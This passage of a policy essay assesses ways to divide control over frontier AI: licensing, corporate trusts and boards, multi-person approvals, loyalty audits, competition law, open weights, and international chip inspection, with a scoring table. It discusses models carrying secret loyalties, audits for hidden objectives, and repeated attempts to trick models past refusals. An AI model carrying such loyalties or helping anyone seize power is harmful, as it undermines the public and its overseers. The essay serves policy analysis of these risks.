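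Letting companies appeal in court would address part of Le Pogam's objection. They would have less reason to fear the agency, provided that the judge could see the classified tests and had to rule within weeks. The agency could also be run by several commissioners from different parties, serving fixed terms, and publish how long it took to review each company's models. Without such protections, a president who controlled the agency could approve his supporters' models quickly and keep their competitors waiting. But an official who can only block a model is less dangerous than someone who can use it, because the official can't order it to do anything.

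The objection about regulatory capture is still partly right. The companies know far more about frontier models than any agency does, so they will supply much of the expertise behind the standards. Officials who hope to work for a company later may avoid offending it. Courts often defer to regulators on technical questions. These problems are reasons to involve universities, smaller competitors and foreign testing institutes in writing the standards, though this would reduce the companies' influence, not eliminate it.

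Capture can also make rules too weak, which Sacks doesn't discuss. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but notes that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. Companies drafted that bill in October 2026, and according to Common Dreams, it would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when the model posed imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic's lobbying therefore went against what its chief executive now recommends. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities, and Bullock suggests testing this by writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

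Von Thun wouldn't leave AI unregulated either. He points to the duties in the EU's AI Act and objects to letting companies decide what counts as safe. On this view, the risk of regulatory capture is a reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, and perhaps to make them stricter than the companies would like.

### Would the rules hand China the lead?

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks predicts that China will win if American companies have to wait for approval. This objection assumes that the American lead is small enough to lose, that the rules would slow American companies a lot, and that Chinese companies would keep their pace.

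Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, and Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months. The time lost to a 60-day wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If it doubles the speed, 60 days of work with the old model would have taken 30 with the new one, so the company loses 30 days. With three new models a year, it would lose about three months, and a seven-month lead would last a little over two years. If each model makes research only 10% faster, the company loses less than a week per wait and the lead would last more than ten years. The objection is therefore strongest when AI is accelerating its own development, which is also when the wait is most useful.

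Alberto, like Mowshowitz, thinks China is too far behind for a modest slowdown to matter much. Chinese companies might also slow down when American ones do, because some of their progress comes from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the leaders release stronger models less often, the followers have less to copy, though this would help only with models on sale.

The objection applies to some rules more than others. Disclosure takes a company very little time. Stricter security could even protect the American lead, since a foreign government that stole a private model would gain months of progress at once. The objection applies much more strongly to a ban that covered only the United States.

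Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists what he wants:

- no exports of AI chips or chip-making equipment to China;
- no remote access from China to data centres elsewhere;
- better protection for trained parameters and secret methods;
- stronger measures against distillation.

He backs three export-control bills, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. OpenAI also reportedly supports chip restrictions. Such controls could give American companies more time, but smugglers may get around them, and cheaper training methods would make them less effective. Von Thun's concern also applies here, because the controls benefit the companies that ask for them.

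Export controls may make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei wants both the controls and an agreement. The two could work together if the United States offered to relax some controls in return for limits it could verify, but not if China believed the controls would stay regardless of what China did.

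A rule that binds each side only as long as the other complies would remove much of the fear of falling behind. In his September essay, Amodei described four possible levels of agreement between countries, from easiest to hardest: banning clearly dangerous uses of AI, testing models jointly before release, limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, and slowing or pausing development more broadly. He thinks the last is unlikely soon because a country could cheat without the others noticing.

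The Blaze worries that any such agreement would let foreign governments restrict the output of American models. An agreement could avoid this by covering only weapons, hacking and the speed of development. Verification would be much harder. Joint tests before release are fairly easy to check, because everyone can see when a model goes on sale. A limit on self-improvement is harder to check, because it applies to work inside a private data centre. Satellites can show that the building is there and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether the company is using its chips to serve customers or to design the next model. Each country would have to admit the other's inspectors, or at least inspectors both trusted, and American companies are still negotiating how much to show American inspectors.

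## How could control over the strongest AI be divided?

Suppose an AI company far ahead of its rivals obeyed every rule that Amodei has proposed. Licensed testers would approve its models, evaluators would work in its offices, and the company would wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next. It would be less likely to cause a disaster but just as powerful, because its executives would still have the best AI in the world and decide what to use it for.

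Control is divided only if people outside the executives' circle can overrule the executives, replace them or do without them. A licensing agency has a little of this power because it can block a model, but it can't stop the company from using an approved model to overtake everyone else.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) distinguish economic, physical and official power from power over what people know and which stories they hear. They want checks and balances like those between branches of government. Their distinction is useful because a remedy may divide one kind of power and leave the others alone. Breaking up a cloud company, for example, would not limit the power of a president who commanded robot soldiers. They also count advanced AI systems as a separate actor alongside people, companies and the state. That is less helpful here, because an AI system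 that obeys a company's executives adds to their power and can't check it.

### Boards and trusts that can overrule executives

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic has split the votes between several groups, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*:

| Who votes | What they decide |
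|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| The seven founders | Cast 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Public investors | Cast the remaining 49.9% on general matters |
| Other employees | Vote on a few limited matters |
| Business partners | Generally have no vote |

Anthropic wants the trust to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They can't dismiss Amodei themselves, but they could elect directors who would.

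The founders decide by majority how to cast their votes, so any four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. Four people are harder to corrupt than one, but the founders include a brother and sister and have stayed together since they left OpenAI, so they may rarely disagree.

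There is little evidence of the trust using its power against the company's managers. Shortly before the listing, the board had seven seats, four of them for directors elected by the trust, according to the forum writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. One of those four was vacant, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others, with Amodei, the chief executive, entitled to break a tie. The trust didn't have the majority it was entitled to while that seat stayed empty. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or reversed a management decision. It may have influenced decisions in private, but outsiders can't read the agreement that governs it.

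Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, will sit on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent but exempts companies with a controlling holder, which here is the trust. The arrangement protects Anthropic well from investors who might want it to drop expensive precautions, but it does much less to protect other people from the founders.

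On 17 November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the directors of the business, and its safety committee can stop a release. But when the current structure began in October 2025, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so they were largely overseeing themselves.

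OpenAI's board failed in 2023 because the company was worth little without its staff. Once AI agents do most of the work, a board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing a walkout, provided the agents obeyed the board. If they obeyed the chief executive instead, the board would have even less power than OpenAI's had in 2023. Forethought therefore recommends that a company's AI refuse to help executives undermine the board's oversight.

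### Locks on the model

Forethought would also require several people to approve the most sensitive uses of AI inside a company, such as running a model without its refusals or training a new one with a lot of computing power. The more computing power a project needed, the more people would have to agree. Different teams would control different stages of development, so that nobody could alter a model from start to finish. The American military already requires at least two officers to act together to launch a nuclear missile from its bases.

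Suppose a chief executive wants to use an unrestricted model for an improper purpose and needs approval from three people, each of whom independently has a 30% chance of agreeing. He gets all three approvals less than 3% of the time. But if he can replace anyone who refuses, he will get three approvals after asking ten people on average. About seven of them will have refused, and any of those might warn somebody. Requiring three approvals therefore works much better if he can't choose or dismiss the approvers and if the board hears about every refusal.

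The model itself could refuse some requests. Forethought wants developers to train models not to break the law, help anyone get around a company's security, or insert a secret loyalty into another model. But if a model complied as often as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI tried to trick it into helping with hacking, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

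Help with seizing power may be harder to recognise than help with hacking, because each request can look innocent. Planning a lobbying campaign, for instance, is legal. Forethought suggests that companies keep records and review a user's requests across many sessions, taking the user's job into account. This wouldn't stop an insider who could retrain the model to remove its refusals.

Someone also has to decide what a model should do when the law is unclear. Forethought sees a danger in each of the obvious answers:

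- If the model does what the authors of its rules intended, they could have intentions that nobody else can find in the text.
- If it obeys a committee, as people obey a court, the committee could stage a coup. Soldiers would ignore a court that declared itself the government, but the model might not.
- If it relies on its own reading of the rules, it might act on a loophole that nobody foresaw.

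Forethought's firmest advice is to test the rules in advance on a huge number of cases, including absurd ones. That would expose many mistakes, but people would still have to agree on the right answer in each case.

An audit for secret loyalties checks whether somebody has tampered with a model. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Forethought wants auditors to have access to the parameters and training data and, ideally, the training code and its history. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a finished model and keeping copies in several places, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered the model.

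Nobody knows whether auditors could find a loyalty that a superhuman AI had helped to hide. They have the best chance while several companies have models of similar strength, because they can then use one company's AI to examine another's. Audits also don't prevent loyalty that isn't secret. If a president openly orders robots that obey him above all, an audit will only confirm that the robots match the contract.

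### Dividing power between companies

Competition law lets a court block a merger, ban exclusive deals or break up a company that abuses a monopoly. The American government sued AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system, in 1974, and the company broke up in 1984. The government sued Google over internet search in 2020, and in 2025 a judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors but let it keep its Chrome browser.

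Five to ten years is very slow in an industry where the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. American law also generally allows a company to win a monopoly by making a better product, even if its private AI did the research.

Marciniak considers competition law necessary but not sufficient. He worries most about a service that people need and can't easily replace, run by a provider whose decisions nobody can examine or challenge. Even in a concentrated market, rules that make it easier to move data and software to another supplier would weaken a company's hold on its customers, and a right to appeal would help someone whose account it had closed.

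A law could also forbid the same company from both running a big cloud business and developing frontier models. The European Union similarly requires varying degrees of independence between electricity grids and power stations, so that a grid owner can't favour its own power. Under such a law, Google would have to separate its cloud business from Gemini, and Anthropic would no longer rent chips from a competitor. Forethought favours this separation too.

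However, cloud companies have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. If a strict law also banned such investments, fewer developers might be able to afford a frontier model. Separation would also do little to close the gap if one developer pulled far ahead of all the others.

Another option is for a company to keep a dangerous capability from the public but give it to several independent bodies at once. Forethought strongly opposes letting one person or group have sole access. Withholding a capability from everyone is safe only if nobody can get around the safeguards, because anyone who did would be the only one to have it. How widely to share depends on the capability:

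| Capability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Very few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | At first only people who secure critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and government testing institutes |
| Strategy, including political strategy | The public where possible, and otherwise staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

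OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Fairwind already share hacking capabilities with outside defenders. But the companies choose the members and can presumably remove them. A legislator who wanted to use AI to check on a president would need access that neither the president nor the company could cut off. She would also need enough computing power, since the same model is much less useful to someone with a thousandth of the chips. Each additional organisation with access also gives thieves another place to break in.

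### Open-weight release and public computers

Open-weight release spreads AI further than any other remedy. People who download a model have its trained parameters on their own computers, so the developer can't cut them off or charge them more. This spreads power, but it also spreads misuse, because the developer can't cut off a terrorist either.

Releasing a model's weights openly would give some attackers nearly everything they needed, but would give the developer's rivals only part of what they needed to compete. A single copy may be enough to guide someone through making a pathogen, but economic and political power depends more on how many copies someone can run. A university running 30 copies of an equally good model would be running a thousandth as many as Anthropic's busiest platform.

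Forethought thinks strategic advice is usually safe to share with the public, but help with weapons isn't. A developer can't easily release one without the other, because a frontier model can provide both and users can train away its refusals. The developer could leave data about pathogens out of training, or release a model only after defenders have used it to fix their systems. The best open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by about four months, which gives defenders some time, although the delay wasn't chosen for that purpose.

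Governments could also build computing facilities for people who can't afford their own. Marciniak wants universities to have enough computing power to test companies' claims without relying on those companies. Free cloud credits don't provide that independence, because they may steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider.

Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which came fully into service in 2025, cost about £225 million. Anthropic would spend that much in about six days at the rate it spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Researchers can use a public facility of this size to test models and study their safety, but not to keep up with companies like Anthropic. A government that owns the computers can favour friendly researchers, so an independent body should decide who uses them.

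### Between companies and the state

A government that buys AI from several companies is less dependent on any of them. NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts, and when Boeing's capsule developed faults in 2024, its crew eventually came home in a SpaceX capsule. For autonomous weapons, Forethought also recommends that the suppliers use AI from different developers, because otherwise one developer's secretly loyal model could compromise every supplier's weapons. It also recommends giving the weapons an off switch that people control and that doesn't rely on the AI.

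Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses a request. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, but another supplier might not have insisted on any. Buying from several companies therefore makes a government less dependent on each of them, but gives citizens less protection against misuse by the government itself.

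Legal limits on what the state may do with AI are a more direct protection. Forethought proposes that government AI should never serve a party or an official's private interests, and that no single person should control enough autonomous weapons for a coup. An army could put a different human officer in charge of each small group of weapons, so that a general would still need the officers' cooperation, or it could require several people to approve any order to a large group. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that a country should never use such weapons against its own citizens.

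The United States has had a limit of this kind since 1878, when the Posse Comitatus Act generally barred the army from enforcing the law at home. But the main exception, the Insurrection Act, largely leaves it to the president to decide when to use troops. A limit on military AI would be similarly weak if the president could lift it by declaring an emergency.

Courts and legislatures have to enforce such limits, and Forethought wants them to have much better information. Legislators from every major party would learn what the government's AI can do and how officials use it, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders to autonomous weapons. Secrecy makes this hard. Since 1978, a special American court has reviewed requests for intelligence surveillance, usually hearing only the government's side, and it has rejected very few. Judges overseeing military AI would probably do no better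 if they saw only what the army chose to show them.

Effective oversight also requires expertise. According to the Associated Press, the American government's AI testing institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Anthropic takes in $10 million in just over an hour.

### One project or international inspection?

Governments might develop the strongest AI themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot and eventually take in the remaining frontier projects. If these were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, four American projects would become one. Belfield thinks this could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects run by technology giants or by a single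 country. One project is also easier to protect than four, and its members would no longer be racing each other.

But a single project would remove several obstacles to a coup. Forethought points out that no other developer would have AI good enough to audit the project's models, and that the project would face no competitive pressure to share its best capabilities. The army would also depend on one supplier, so a single secret loyalty or security flaw could affect all its systems. Forethought advises against merging the projects unless other risks make it necessary. If governments merge them anyway, it wants courts, legislators and preferably allied countries to oversee the merged project, and several organisations to sell access to the project's models.

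Allies can act as a check because a president can't dismiss them, but their veto is worth more if the president's country can't do without them. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain each promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945, so its veto didn't prevent the bomb's use. The following year Congress cut Britain off from American atomic secrets, and most of its members didn't know the agreement existed. The United States partly depends on allies for AI, since TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips with machines from the Dutch company ASML.

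Belfield also describes a system that could leave the projects separate and put them under international inspection, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty:

1. Each country requires developers to assess the risks before a frontier training run, and to report large data centres.
2. An International AI Agency helps to align these national rules and monitors whether countries enforce them. Later it inspects data centres.
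3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country can't import advanced AI chips unless the agency has certified its rules.

Every advanced chip would be registered under a unique number. Auditors might send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This protects trade secrets, but it also means the auditor can't tell research from customer service.

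The AI industry is easier to police than the nuclear industry in that it has fewer key suppliers. Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But he acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if developers needed less computing power or could spread training across many sites. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years, and inspectors could miss a data centre of that size much more easily.

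The nuclear precedent is mixed. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s and missed its secret weapons programme. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s.

A bigger problem for dividing control is that the treaty let five countries keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, while the other members agreed not to acquire any. A chip agreement on this model could stop dangerous AI from spreading but leave the strongest systems with the United States and a few of its companies. Belfield's agency would also have a duty to promote access to AI and share its benefits. Other countries would have little reason to join if it neglected that duty.

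### Burnham's proposed compact

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. Britain has published principles for it but no treaty text. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
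- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A single company with overwhelming power could satisfy all four, so such a compact would make AI safer without dividing control over it. Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries would do more to spread power, because a government that can test models itself relies less on what American companies tell it.

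The negotiations will be difficult. In September the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, which neither the United States nor China endorsed, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block an agreement there. Britain might therefore settle for a regulatory "coalition of the willing", an aim reported in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Such a coalition couldn't bind the American government, but its members could set conditions for selling AI in their own markets.

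Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, so slow talks could delay domestic rules too. If the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will be about eight times as long by the summit. Burnham acknowledges that the world can't wait until then, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

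### Scoring the options

The scores below are judgements about how each option would change the situation of late 2026. In the middle three columns, 2 means the option would reduce the danger a lot, 1 somewhat and 0 hardly at all. A negative score means it would increase the danger. Feasibility runs from 1 (hard) to 3 (easy).

The scores shouldn't be added up, because one successful coup could outweigh many smaller harms. The options also work best in combination. For example, requiring several approvers makes it harder for one executive to misuse a model, but doesn't protect citizens whose government has the only copy. Sharing restricted capabilities helps those citizens, but gives thieves more targets.

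| Option | Misuse by outsiders | Abuse by insiders | Abuse by the state | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards and trusts | 0: they oversee executives, not users | 1: they can remove a chief executive, but OpenAI's staff reversed this | 0: they have no authority over officials | 3: Anthropic and OpenAI have them |
| Several approvers | 1: one careless employee can't release an unrestricted model | 2: a plotter needs accomplices | 1: armies can use the same rule | 2: it slows research |
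| Models that refuse to help seize power | 1: they also refuse outside plotters, until one finds a trick | 1: insiders may be able to retrain them | 1: they help unless the state demands its own version | 2: the training methods exist, but hard cases remain |
| Audits for secret loyalties | 1: they may find a loyalty planted by foreign hackers | 1: they may miss a well-hidden one | 0: a leader can demand loyalty openly | 2: auditors need very deep access |
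| Competition law | 0: it doesn't limit who uses a model | 1: it keeps rivals in business | 0: it targets companies | 2: the laws exist, but cases take years |
| Separating cloud and model businesses | 0: the same people can use the models | 1: no company controls both layers | 0: the state can put pressure on both | 1: it needs a new law and may cut off funding |
| Sharing restricted capabilities | −1: thieves have more targets | 2: no executive has the best AI alone | 1: opponents get equal advice, but not equal force | 2: limited programmes exist |
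| Open-weight release | −2: nobody can monitor users or recall the model | 1: it ends exclusive access, but not the advantage in chips | 1: the state can't easily switch off citizens' copies | 3: a developer can do it alone |
| Public computing | 0: operators can vet users | 1: outsiders can test companies' claims | 0: the state may control access | 2: small facilities exist, but frontier ones cost far more |
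| Several government suppliers | 0: other customers are unaffected | 2: one company can't compromise every system | 0: the state can replace a supplier that refuses | 3: governments already do this |
| Legal limits on government use | 0: they bind officials | 0: they don't bind companies | 1: they help, but emergencies create exceptions | 1: leaders would have to limit themselves |
| Courts and legislatures | 0: they act too slowly to stop an attack | 1: they can question executives under oath | 2: they can withhold money and overturn orders | 2: they exist but lack expertise |
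| A single state-led project | 1: there is less to guard | −2: no rival can check it | −2: the government controls the best AI | 1: rival companies would have to merge |
| International inspection | 1: it makes chips harder to divert | 1: it can expose secret training runs | 0: it doesn't protect citizens from their own government | 1: it needs both the United States and China |
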